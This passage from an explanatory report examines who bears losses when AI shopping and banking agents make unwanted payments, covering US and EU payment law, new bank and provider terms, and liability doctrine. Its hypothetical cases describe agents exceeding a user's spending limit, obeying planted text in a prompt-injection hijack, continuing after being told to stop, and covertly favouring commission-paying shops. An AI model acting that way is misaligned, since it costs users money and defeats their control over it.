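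This is the most promising of the proposals because providers would stop disguising their agents and platforms could no longer block them arbitrarily. Much would depend on who sets the standard. If Amazon wrote it, Amazon could make the test impossible to pass. An independent certifier would avoid that, but the cost of certification could keep small providers out and leave users with agents from only a few large companies.

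Regulators could act against some blocking without a new law. *The Agentic Web* suggests that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat it as deception if a platform promises customers full access but secretly blocks or degrades their agents. That wouldn't help Muse's users much, since Amazon told them it had blocked the agent.

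## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money

A user who owes a shop $480 for coffee she never wanted may still get the money back from her bank. Contract law determines what she owes the shop, while payment law determines when the bank must restore money that left her account. In the United States, the bank's duty depends mainly on whether the payment was "unauthorized," and the rules for bank accounts differ from those for credit cards.

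Many of these rules protect only consumers. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank's agreement states that the federal limits on liability "do not apply to business accounts." An office that pays for its coffee from a business account therefore has much weaker rights against the bank. Suppose instead that the user in each case pays from a personal account.

### What makes a transfer unauthorized

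The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards, online transfers and most other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, though generally not wire transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank bears most or all of the loss from an unauthorized transfer.

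This definition has an exception that matters a great deal for agents. If the consumer "furnished" someone with the access device, meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account, that person's transfers are not unauthorized until the consumer notifies the bank that she no longer permits them. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly counts a username and password as an access device. In an example from the regulation's official commentary, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave, and the consumer is fully liable unless she has notified the bank.

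A woman who lends her brother her debit card and PIN to withdraw $50 can't recover from the bank if he takes $480. The bank had no way of knowing about the $50 limit, and she chose to give him the card.

An account holder is better protected against a stranger who gets her card by robbery or fraud, because the commentary treats that stranger's transfers as unauthorized. In *Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981), a man pretending to report a broken cash machine watched a customer enter his code, borrowed the customer's card to "test" the machine and withdrew $400. A New York court held that the customer had not furnished access, because he never gave the man the code.

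If a dispute reaches court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorized. When a consumer reports an error, the bank usually has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount in the meantime. Carelessness doesn't increase the consumer's share of the loss, even if she wrote the PIN on the card.

### How much of an unauthorized transfer the user pays

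| What happened | The most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| She reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning about it | $50 |
| She reports it later than that | $500 |
| She doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it | Any later transfers that a timely report would have prevented, with no cap |

Suppose a thief steals a user's banking password and she finds out on Monday. If the thief transfers $480 that evening and she calls the bank on Tuesday, she bears $50 of the loss and the bank bears $430. If she doesn't tell the bank and the thief makes the transfer on Friday instead, she can lose the whole $480, provided the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the transfer.

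The first two limits may not apply to agents, because they depend on the loss or theft of an access device. After a hijack, the user still has her password, and the agent provider still has whatever access she gave it. According to the table that federal bank examiners use, a consumer owes nothing for an unauthorized transfer that didn't involve a lost or stolen device, if she reports it within the 60 days. The statute's $50 cap covers unauthorized transfers more generally, so a bank might still claim that much. But the cap doesn't apply to authorized transfers, and the main dispute with agents is whether a transfer was authorized.

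### Whether software can be a "person"

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization. A software agent is neither, so a payment it makes can be read in two main ways.

On one reading, the user made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool. The transfer then can't be unauthorized, because nobody else initiated it. This reading resembles the tool model in contract law and the Ninth Circuit's description of Comet in Amazon's case against Perplexity. It creates a problem when the user wants to stop the agent, because the regulation lets her end another person's authority by notifying the bank but has no procedure for ending her authority over her own account.

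On the other reading, the agent provider is the person, since it is an organization and the user gave it access. This reading fits Muse, which stores a user's credentials in Meta's cloud. It also fits a remote browser that stays logged in to the user's bank. It fits a browser extension less well, because the user logged in on her own computer and may never have given the provider a password. If the agent pays with a debit card saved at a shop, the user gave it access to the shop account, but it is unclear whether this also counts as furnishing the card.

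Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that no court or regulator has yet decided whether an agent falls within the exception. *Agentic AI Payments*, a January 2026 paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, warns that the usual limit on liability "may not apply when agents are involved," because the law can make a consumer pay when she gives a card or credentials to another person who then misuses them.

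If a fraudster is involved, a court could also treat the fraudster as the person who initiated the transfer, using the agent much as a thief uses a stolen card.

### The $480 from a bank account

In Case 2, the broken limit, the user probably bears the $480 loss under either main reading. If she acted through a tool, she made the payment herself. If the provider was the person with access, its software exceeded the authority she gave it, as the brother did with the debit card. The condition about benefit also counts against her if she keeps the coffee, since a year's supply is worth something to her. She has a better chance of recovering the money by returning the coffee to the shop or making a claim against the provider.

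Case 3, the hijack, is harder. If the agent is the user's tool, the bank can compare her to a customer whom a fraudster has tricked into sending money. Wells Fargo (2025) had already revised its terms to say that transfers customers authorize do not count as unauthorized "even if you're induced to do so through fraud or deceit." If the provider was the person with access, the bank can again argue that the provider's software merely exceeded its authority.

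The user can answer that nobody deceived her. She did not decide to pay the stranger, and she furnished nothing to him. He obtained use of her account by a trick, like the man at the cash machine. This seems the better view, although the commentary's wording is a problem for her. It refers to a person who obtained the access device, and this stranger only planted text on a page. If she wins, the bank bears $480, or $430 if it can charge her the $50.

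In Case 4, the late revocation, who bears the loss depends on whom she told on Monday. Her message to the agent provider ended its actual authority to make Tuesday's payment, but the exception for furnished access continues until she notifies the bank. If she told only the provider, she may have to bear the $480 loss even though the provider ignored her.

If she also told the bank on Monday, the bank bears the $480 loss under the provider reading. Under the tool reading, the outcome is unclear. She could argue that on Tuesday the provider was running the software on its own behalf and that she wasn't using it.

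The user can notify the bank in person, by telephone or in writing. The message should name the provider and state that she no longer permits its transfers, and she should keep a copy. Canceling an access token in the bank's settings should also work. Changing her password may shut the agent out, but it doesn't notify the bank that she has withdrawn permission. Neither does removing a saved card from a shop account, if the agent pays that way.

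### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, however late she reports it. She often owes nothing. According to the official commentary, the issuer can't hold her liable if someone used only the card number, as in a telephone order, because the issuer gave the seller no way to identify the user.

Regulation Z defines unauthorized use more narrowly than Regulation E. Under Regulation Z, the person using the card must lack actual, implied and apparent authority, whereas Regulation E's basic definition refers only to actual authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. He said he had also written to American Express, asking it not to let the account exceed $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50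 limit on the cardholder's liability did not apply, because he had knowingly let the associate use the card.

Case 2 is the same, except with an agent in place of the associate and $50 in place of $500. The user could argue that her case is different because she didn't lend her card to anyone, but she would then have to explain why a purchase by her own software wasn't hers.

She is in a stronger position in Case 3 because, under the commentary to Regulation Z, a transaction that someone initiates through fraud is unauthorized even if that person never obtained the card. That wording fits a hijack better than Regulation E's. In Case 4, she again has to notify the issuer, not just the agent provider.

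Credit cards have another advantage in disputes with shops. The user can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. With a debit card, the money has already left her account. A credit card also lets her raise some of her defenses against the shop with the issuer, for purchases over $50 made in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, though it is uncertain how that distance limit applies to online orders. Those defenses could get her a refund in Case 2 if the shop received her $50 limit and contract law releases her from the order. A panel of payments specialists discussed these differences between debit and credit at a conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

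The likely results, before any refund from the shop or claim against the agent provider, are:

| | Bank account, if the user counts as acting | Bank account, if the provider counts as the person with access | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2 (broken limit) | User $480 | User $480 | Probably user $480 |
| Case 3 (hijack) | User $480 | Disputed | Probably issuer $480 |
| Case 4, only the provider told | User $480 | User $480 | Probably user $480 |
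| Case 4, bank or issuer told on Monday | Unclear | Bank $480 | Probably issuer $480 |

If a court treats the fraudster as the person who initiated the payment, the bank bears the loss in Case 3 for debit too.

Card companies also make promises that go beyond the law. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the major networks voluntarily give cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions and extra rights to reverse a charge. They pay for this with fees from merchants. But zero liability doesn't help in Case 2 if the network considers the payment authorized. American Express's purchase protection is also voluntary and covers only the purchases and losses listed in its terms. Before relying on such a guarantee, users can check whether it covers an agent's mistake or only theft and damage.

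An agent might also choose a payment method with none of these protections. The Consumer Bankers Association's paper predicts that some crypto platforms and AI companies will steer payments away from card networks, perhaps through stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. An agent told to find the lowest price could choose such a method to avoid a 2% fee. On a $480 order, the user would save $9.60 but might lose the right to dispute the payment.

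### The European rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies consenting, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. A record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that she authorized the payment.

The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has good grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The customer may bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or breached her security duties through gross negligence.

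Banks must also use strong customer authentication for most online payments, usually with two factors such as a phone and a fingerprint. The check must be linked to the amount and the payee. In Case 2, the user would therefore often see the $480 on her phone before the payment went through, and in Case 3 she might see the stranger's name. If she approves the payment, her bank has good evidence that she authorized it. If the bank skipped the check, she bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently.

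A bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent her password was grossly negligent. But PSD2 lets licensed companies start payments from customers' accounts. If such a company is responsible for an unauthorized payment, the bank refunds the customer first and the company then compensates the bank. This arrangement doesn't cover agent providers without a license.

In November 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed to replace PSD2 with the Payment Services Regulation, but PSD2's liability rules still govern payments until the new ones apply. The regulation would require banks to refund many customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank. Because this protection is for deceived customers, it wouldn't obviously help someone whose agent broke a spending limit.

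### What the banks did in October and November

In one week in October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported on October 23 that banks were finding agents they had not vetted in customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their passwords in breach of the banks' terms. Several banks then rewrote those terms to specify who would pay for losses.

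JPMorgan's changes took effect on October 27. As Colliander describes them, they forbid third parties to log in with a customer's credentials. A customer who lets in an outside AI anyway accepts all the risks and losses, including those from acts the customer didn't intend. On the same day, Bank of America warned customers not to give agents their login details. PNC changed its terms in mid-November, and Citizens emailed customers a similar message.

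In a new Section H from November, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer uses one anyway, the bank will "consider any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You." The same applies if the agent leaks the customer's credentials and somebody else uses them. Citi accepts no obligation to investigate, even if the agent acts against the customer's instructions. The customer is also responsible for acts that exceed the authority they gave the agent, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law."

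Wells Fargo's Section 15 took effect on November 24. Faisal quotes it as treating an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification." The bank does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities," and the customer bears the risk even if someone manipulated the agent, for example through prompt injection. The customer is also responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization," for keeping evidence of the revocation, and for producing that evidence if the bank asks. Customers remain responsible for what the agent does until they notify the bank. These provisions are subject to applicable law.

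Customers received a milder notice. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) explains that requests from an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". It mentions responsibilities for managing the tool's access but doesn't mention keeping evidence.

The new terms differ less from earlier ones than the headlines suggested. An older version of Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, with no section on AI, already treats any access with valid codes as "duly authorized." In May 2026, Wells Fargo already made customers responsible for everything their human delegates did, "including those you did not want or intend." But it also let customers limit those delegates, for instance by allowing someone to view an account without making transactions. The bank could presumably offer similar limits for software, and in Section 15 it reserves the right to make customers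 register their agents.

### Whether the terms are enforceable

A bank can't remove Regulation E's protections by contract. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (15 U.S.C. § 1693l) forbids agreements that waive a consumer's rights under the Act, except to settle an existing dispute. Under the official commentary, no agreement may make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorized transfer than the regulation allows.

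Wells Fargo's new term making the customer responsible until she notifies the bank closely follows the law's exception for furnished access. If a court accepts that the exception covers agent providers, the term takes away no protection the law gives her. Making her pay in Case 2 would probably be lawful for the same reason.

Other terms are on weaker ground:

- Leaked credentials. A thief who steals a password from an agent provider is not someone to whom the customer furnished it. Citi's term would nevertheless treat the thief's transfers as authorized, and the sentence that does so lacks the exception for applicable law.
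- Notice to the bank. Citi's Section H doesn't mention revocation. If the bank used it to charge a customer for transfers made after she had told Citi to stop accepting them, it would be taking away a right the Act gives her.
- Investigation. A bank has to investigate when a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer, so Citi can't rely on a term that releases it from investigating whether the agent had authority.
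- Proof of revocation. Once the customer has notified Wells Fargo, the law doesn't also require her to prove what she told the agent provider. In court, the burden of proving authorization is on the bank.

The banks' best defense is that these customers aren't giving up any right, because a payment made by the customer's own tool was never unauthorized. That may be the correct reading of the statute, but a contract can't make it correct. If a contract could settle the question by calling a transfer "initiated directly by you", a bank could describe a pickpocket's withdrawals the same way, and section 1693l would be useless.

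Courts may take years to decide this. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to arbitration and bars class actions, so a customer who loses $480 would usually have to bring her own private case. The Act helps a little by allowing successful consumers to recover attorney's fees. Meanwhile, a contract term can discourage people from claiming a refund even if no court would enforce it.

State officials may act sooner. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on December 8. The inquiry concerns fairness, which is broader than whether the terms waive a federal right. A term that complies with Regulation E could still be unfair if customers cannot realistically understand or avoid the risk. Federal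 agencies have done less, leaving agents outside their guidance all year while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite, as Pape (2026) reported in September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

### The banks' reasons

The banks' strongest argument is that they can't see what a customer delegated. Colliander reports that a Wells Fargo spokesperson explained the proof requirement by saying that customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank may not know when they do. In Case 2, the bank received an order to pay $480 and paid it. The bank didn't choose the agent or earn anything from the subscription to it, and nobody told the bank about the $50.

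Fraud is another concern. If banks had to refund every payment that a customer blamed on her agent, a dishonest customer could keep the goods and claim that the software had misunderstood her. The bank usually lacks the chat log that would prove her wrong. Banks also worry about the cost of handling complaints. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that customers turn to their bank when a payment goes wrong, whoever caused the problem, and expects inquiries to grow in proportion to the number of payments agents make.

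These are good reasons for not making the bank pay in Case 2. They are weaker in Case 3, where banks have long borne losses from fraud they didn't cause, partly because they can spread the cost and build better defenses. None of these reasons applies once the customer has told the bank to stop.

### The critics' reasons

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay little interest, because moving it is a nuisance. An agent could search for the best rate every day and move the money itself, which would make deposits more expensive for banks, as Colliander notes.

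Banks are also developing their own agents. Luca Cian, a University of Virginia professor whom Colliander quotes from *Wired*, describes them as shutting out outside agents at the same time. JPMorgan is working on a service called Smart Cash that moves customers' money automatically, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, according to PYMNTS. Citi's Section H doesn't apply to agents that Citi itself provides. A bank has better reasons to trust software it has tested, so treating its own agents differently doesn't prove that it is trying to block competitors. But if a bank's terms deter customers from using outside agents and its own agent puts their savings in its own accounts, those customers lose the main benefit of having an agent look for better rates.

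Customers also can't easily judge the risk that the terms give them. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told *Wired* that most people don't know what agents are, though she thinks it reasonable for banks to act now. PYMNTS found that 37% of heavy AI users already use AI as their main tool for managing their finances, but even they can't see how often an agent breaks a limit.

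Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer does everything right and can prove that she told the agent to stop, but it carries on. This is in effect Case 4. Under Wells Fargo's terms, she bears the loss until the bank hears from her. Those terms would be easier to defend if the bank's own app had a "stop this agent" button. A customer who knew where to find it would have a fair chance to protect herself, which she doesn't have if she must find the right wording for a legal notice.

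### Who should pay if not the customer

The banks' terms divide losses between the bank and the customer and leave out the company whose software made the payment. PYMNTS reported that at the November conference held by the payments company The Clearing House, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would be sensible in Case 2, where the provider received the $50 limit and the bank did not. It would also work in Case 4 if the provider ignored the user's message. In Case 3, the provider could reasonably object that a criminal caused the loss, though it can defend against the next attack better than the user can.

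The customer still needs a quick refund. She already has a relationship with her bank, which must investigate within set deadlines, while a dispute with an agent provider could take months. Banks could follow the model of the EU's rule for licensed payment companies by refunding the customer, then recovering the money from the agent provider if it was at fault. This would require an agreement between banks and providers, or a law that gives banks the right to recover the money.

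Bank of America is already writing liability rules with agent developers, according to PYMNTS. The Consumer Bankers Association considers new legislation unlikely in the short term and suggests private rules, like those of the card networks, for everyone involved, including developers, merchants and banks. Such rules could require a provider to pass the user's spending limit to the bank, and make the bank bear the loss if it ignored that limit. They could also be worse for consumers than Regulation E, since the companies would write them. Consumer groups attended the association's 2025 symposium on agent payments, but they would need a vote on the rules to have much influence over who pays.

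## What the maker of the agent owes

A user who can't get her $480 back from the shop or the bank may still have a claim against the agent provider. In Case 2, where the agent exceeded her $50 limit, the provider may have been the only company that knew about the limit. But the provider's terms, which she accepted when she signed up, leave most of the risk with her.

### Who is responsible under the providers' terms

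OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, have a section on Dots and other agents that tells users, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The user must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and promptly raise any payment errors with her bank or payment provider. Citi and Wells Fargo now treat an agent's payments as the customer's own, so if she reports an error to her bank as OpenAI instructs, the bank may send her back to OpenAI.

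Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions," meaning whatever the software does on her behalf, and warn that these may not "operate as you intended." They also tell her not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This instruction is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic made the default a year later so that users wouldn't have to check each step.

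Google's help page for the Chrome browser's agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, makes users responsible for the agent's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases." Google's December 2025 terms for one of its business products, *Gemini Enterprise*, made the customer "solely responsible" for supervising agents and for everything they do.

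Meta took the same position at Moltbook, a social network for agents. Digital Today reported that Moltbook changed its terms a few days after Meta bought it in March 2026. The new terms made users solely responsible for their agents' acts and omissions, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Those terms apply to a social network, not to purchases through Muse.

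Users of Perplexity's Comet can pause or stop the agent at any time and watch a record of its activity, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted at MIT. These controls make it easier for a provider to argue that the user was in charge, but only if the user was watching the agent.

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit what they will pay. The figures for OpenAI come from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026).

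| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Warranties | None ("as is") | None ("as is") |
| Damages excluded | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost data | All damages, including direct ones |
| Cap on what remains | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Cap after a year at $20 a month | $240 | $120 |
| Must a private user cover the company's losses from her use? | No, only businesses must | Yes |

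Even if the user proves the provider was at fault, she could therefore recover at most half of her $480 from OpenAI or a quarter from Anthropic. Both companies apply these limits only as far as the law allows. OpenAI sends most disputes to individual arbitration but leaves small claims court open, which is probably the right place for a $480 claim.

### Where consumer law overrides the terms

European law allows much less of this. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at her expense. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that inappropriately limit her rights when the business fails to perform.

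Google's terms differ by region. In the European Economic Area (EEA), the limits in the section for business users don't affect the protections that all Google users have. In July 2026, Google added disclaimers about AI output to its terms only for users outside the EEA, according to its notice to those users, *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026).

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and a business can't contract out of this. If the content damages a consumer's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the business must repair the damage or pay compensation. A user whose agent deleted her folder of invoices might have a claim under that rule if she was acting as a consumer.

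She has less protection under US law. California law governs OpenAI's terms, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also voids caps on damages for willful injury. But an agent's ordinary mistake isn't willful. A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but $100 caps are common in consumer software and a judge may well enforce one.

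### What the user would have to prove

To claim breach of contract, the user must show that the provider broke a promise. The terms contain few promises, so she would look at the advertising. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that Muse checks with people before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase." A separate program called the Sentinel also has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. If Muse spent $480 on coffee without asking, the user could argue that these statements were part of the contract. The EU's Digital Content Directive makes the argument easier, because a digital service must generally match what the supplier has said about it in public. But the directive's own remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, and a discount on a $20 subscription would not cover the $480. The directive leaves damages to national law.

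Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and a loss that the breach caused. Providers' own statements can help show that a loss was foreseeable. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta executives acknowledged that people who must approve every small action may start approving reflexively. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled action from completing an unintended task. Such a warning also helps the provider, which can argue that the user knew of the risk and scheduled the task anyway.

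The bigger obstacle is the economic loss rule. US courts generally don't award negligence damages for a purely financial loss, such as an unwanted coffee subscription, unless the parties had a special relationship or the carelessness also injured someone or damaged property.

Product liability in the US has the same limitation, although courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let claims about the design of a chatbot app go ahead. A claimant who alleges a design defect often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. That would be easy in Case 2, since the provider could have used a separate program to enforce the $50 limit, but the claimant would still have only a financial loss to show.

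A claim based on misleading statements avoids this problem, because consumer protection statutes cover lost money. In California, the user generally has to show that she relied on a false or misleading statement and lost money as a result. Fowler, whose agent bought him $31 worth of eggs, might have had such a claim if he had relied on OpenAI's rule that the agent asks before buying. Regulators can also act. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" whose abilities it hadn't tested against a human lawyer's.

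In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published a paper on what agents could mean for consumers and guidance for companies that use them. A business is responsible for what its agent does to customers, as it would be for an employee's conduct, even if another company supplied the software. The authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The guidance mainly covers agents that businesses use with their customers, for example to handle refunds. But a company that sells shopping agents to the public also deals with consumers, so it must describe its product truthfully.

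### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A provider therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the model bought the coffee on its own, without anyone at the company deciding to.

Under AB 316, the user still has to prove everything else. The law creates no new claim and no presumption of fault, and it lets the defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. The provider could still argue in Case 1 that the user should have named a price, and in Case 3 it could blame the stranger who planted the text. The law also contains nothing about caps on damages.

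The law covers anyone who "used" AI, so it can also limit the user's defense. If her agent emails a colleague's medical details to a client and the colleague sues her, she can't argue that the software did it by itself.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An agent already on sale by then can come under the rules if a later update changes it substantially.

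The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's action log. If the provider refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
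- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can then try to rebut it.

The provider can't exclude this liability in its terms, so a $240 cap wouldn't apply. The provider is no less liable because a hacker exploited a weakness that made the product defective, though it may be less liable if the user was careless.

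The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover data that someone uses professionally, even if they also use it privately. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify.

| What the agent did | Is the loss covered? |
|---|---|
| Deleted family photos that have no backup | Probably |
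| Moved the photos to the trash, from which the user restored them free | Probably not, since she lost nothing |
| Deleted an office's invoices | No |
| Bought $480 of coffee nobody wanted | Probably not |
| Paid $480 to a stranger after a hijack | Probably not |

Someone like Yue, who watched an agent empty her inbox, may therefore be entitled to compensation under European product law if the messages were private and she couldn't get them back. She might still have nobody to sue over OpenClaw, because the directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. None of the four $480 cases seems to qualify for compensation.

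The European Commission had proposed another law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who wants her $480 back from an agent provider therefore depends on contract and national law, which vary a good deal. French courts, for instance, award damages for carelessly caused financial loss much more readily than German courts do.

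### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Current law gives the user several possible claims, most of which fit a $480 purchase badly. A simpler rule, which Wagman lists among her options and the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), puts the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The argument has four premises:

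1. The law should keep the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them as low as possible.
2. A party that has to bear a loss will prevent it whenever prevention costs less.
3. For a given type of loss, one party can prevent it more cheaply than the others.
4. Lawmakers or courts can tell which party that is.

People can reject the first premise because they care about who deserves to pay as well as the total cost. If we accept the premise for small commercial losses, the argument depends on the facts.

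Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million users who each give their agent 100 errands a year. One errand in 100,000 breaks a spending limit and loses the user $480, so users lose $480,000 a year in total. A program that checks every errand against the user's limit costs $200,000 a year and stops nine in ten of these errors, saving users $432,000. If users instead spent ten seconds checking each errand, and their time is worth $20 an hour, this would cost them over $5.5 million a year.

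In the same example, it matters who pays for the loss. Each user's expected loss is 48 cents a year, which is too little to make her check orders or look for a safer agent. Across a million users that comes to $480,000 a year, a bill the provider would notice. Where the law puts the loss wouldn't matter much if users could pay the provider to add the check, but a million people can't negotiate over 48 cents each.

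In Case 2, then, the provider should bear the loss, unless it passed the limit on to a shop or bank that had agreed to enforce it but didn't.

Premise 3 is weaker in Case 1, the vague instruction, because either side could easily have prevented the loss. Making the agent ask before starting any subscription still seems easier than relying on users' instructions, since one rule protects everybody and few people who want coffee would think to rule out a subscription. But only the user knows what the office drinks, so she should bear the loss if the agent merely buys the wrong roast.

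In Case 3, the hijack, the stranger could easily have prevented the loss by not stealing, but is unlikely to be found. The user can do very little about text on a page she never saw, while the provider and the bank can at least block or question payments to new recipients. It would be odd to make the user bear the whole loss.

The usual objection is that people take less care when someone else pays. A user who knows she'll get a refund may stop setting limits or reading prompts. The law can deal with this by making her bear part of the loss, as US card rules do with up to $50, or by requiring her to set a limit before she can claim. Even with a full refund, the nuisance of a wrong order gives her some incentive to be careful.

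The objection that small providers may leave the market is harder to answer. One planted text can hijack thousands of agents on the same day. If it cost each of a startup's 5,000 users $480, the bill would be $2.4 million, and the startup might fail before paying anyone. Meta could easily pay that, so strict liability could leave users with only two or three large providers to choose from. But if a company is cheap only because its users cover the losses from its mistakes, they are paying more than the advertised price. Insurance could keep careful small providers in business, though insurers also dislike losses that arrive all at once.

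### Whose side the agent is on

A provider that paid for every mistake could still sell an agent that quietly favors certain shops. Suppose shop A sells a bag of coffee for $40 and pays the provider a 3% commission, while shop B sells the same bag for $38 and pays no commission. If the agent buys from shop A, the provider earns $1.20 and the user pays $2 more than she needed to. The order is within her spending limit, and she would probably never find out.

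A human representative who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Under the Restatement of Agency, a representative must act for the principal's benefit and may not take a payment from the other side without the principal's informed consent. A provider with the same duty would have to choose the coffee in the user's interests and tell her about any commission before relying on her consent to it. It also couldn't use information from her errands against her, for instance by telling a shop the most she would pay.

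Proposals for such duties predate shopping agents. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries," with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues extended the idea in *AI Loyalty* (2020), which calls for systems that put their users' interests first and disclose conflicts of interest. Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organization, has worked with Stanford researchers on "loyal agents" for shoppers.

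Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), a reply to Balkin, that a company can't serve its users loyally if its profits come from advertisers, because its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Doctors and lawyers face conflicts too, but they don't usually make their money by selling access to their patients and clients. The objection is much weaker when the user pays for the agent.

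Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, offers Muse free for most uses. It promises not to share people's conversations with Muse, or the data on Muse's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. This addresses one conflict of interest, but a promise about data doesn't stop a provider from taking commissions or ranking sellers by what they pay. A duty of loyalty would cover both practices. It wouldn't help the user in Case 2, whose agent was careless with her money without serving anyone else's interests, so she needs a duty of care as well.

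### Guarantees and insurance

A guarantee can spare the user an argument about fault. Link, Stripe's wallet, covers Muse with purchase protections that include price drops, returns without a fee and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. If the purchase qualifies, a user who receives coffee she didn't want could return it without proving that anyone made a mistake. The guarantee wouldn't help with a bank transfer to a stranger.

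Providers can also buy insurance against claims. Specialist insurers began selling policies for AI errors in 2025, but since January 2026 new standard wording for US liability policies has let general insurers exclude generative AI.

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose attaching insurance to each transaction. Their Agentic Risk Standard separates the fee for the agent's work from the principal, meaning the user's money that the agent needs for the job. If an agent only writes a report, escrow is enough, meaning a neutral party holds the fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent has to spend the user's money, that money is gone before anyone can check the work, so the standard adds an underwriter, who covers the risk for a premium.

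In their example, a user called Andy has an assistant hire another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Agreement: Both sides sign the same terms, including the task, a $2 fee and what counts as success.
2. Fee: Andy's assistant locks the $2 in escrow.
3. Cover: The underwriter offers to insure the job for a $0.20 premium if the hired agent's side puts up $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium.
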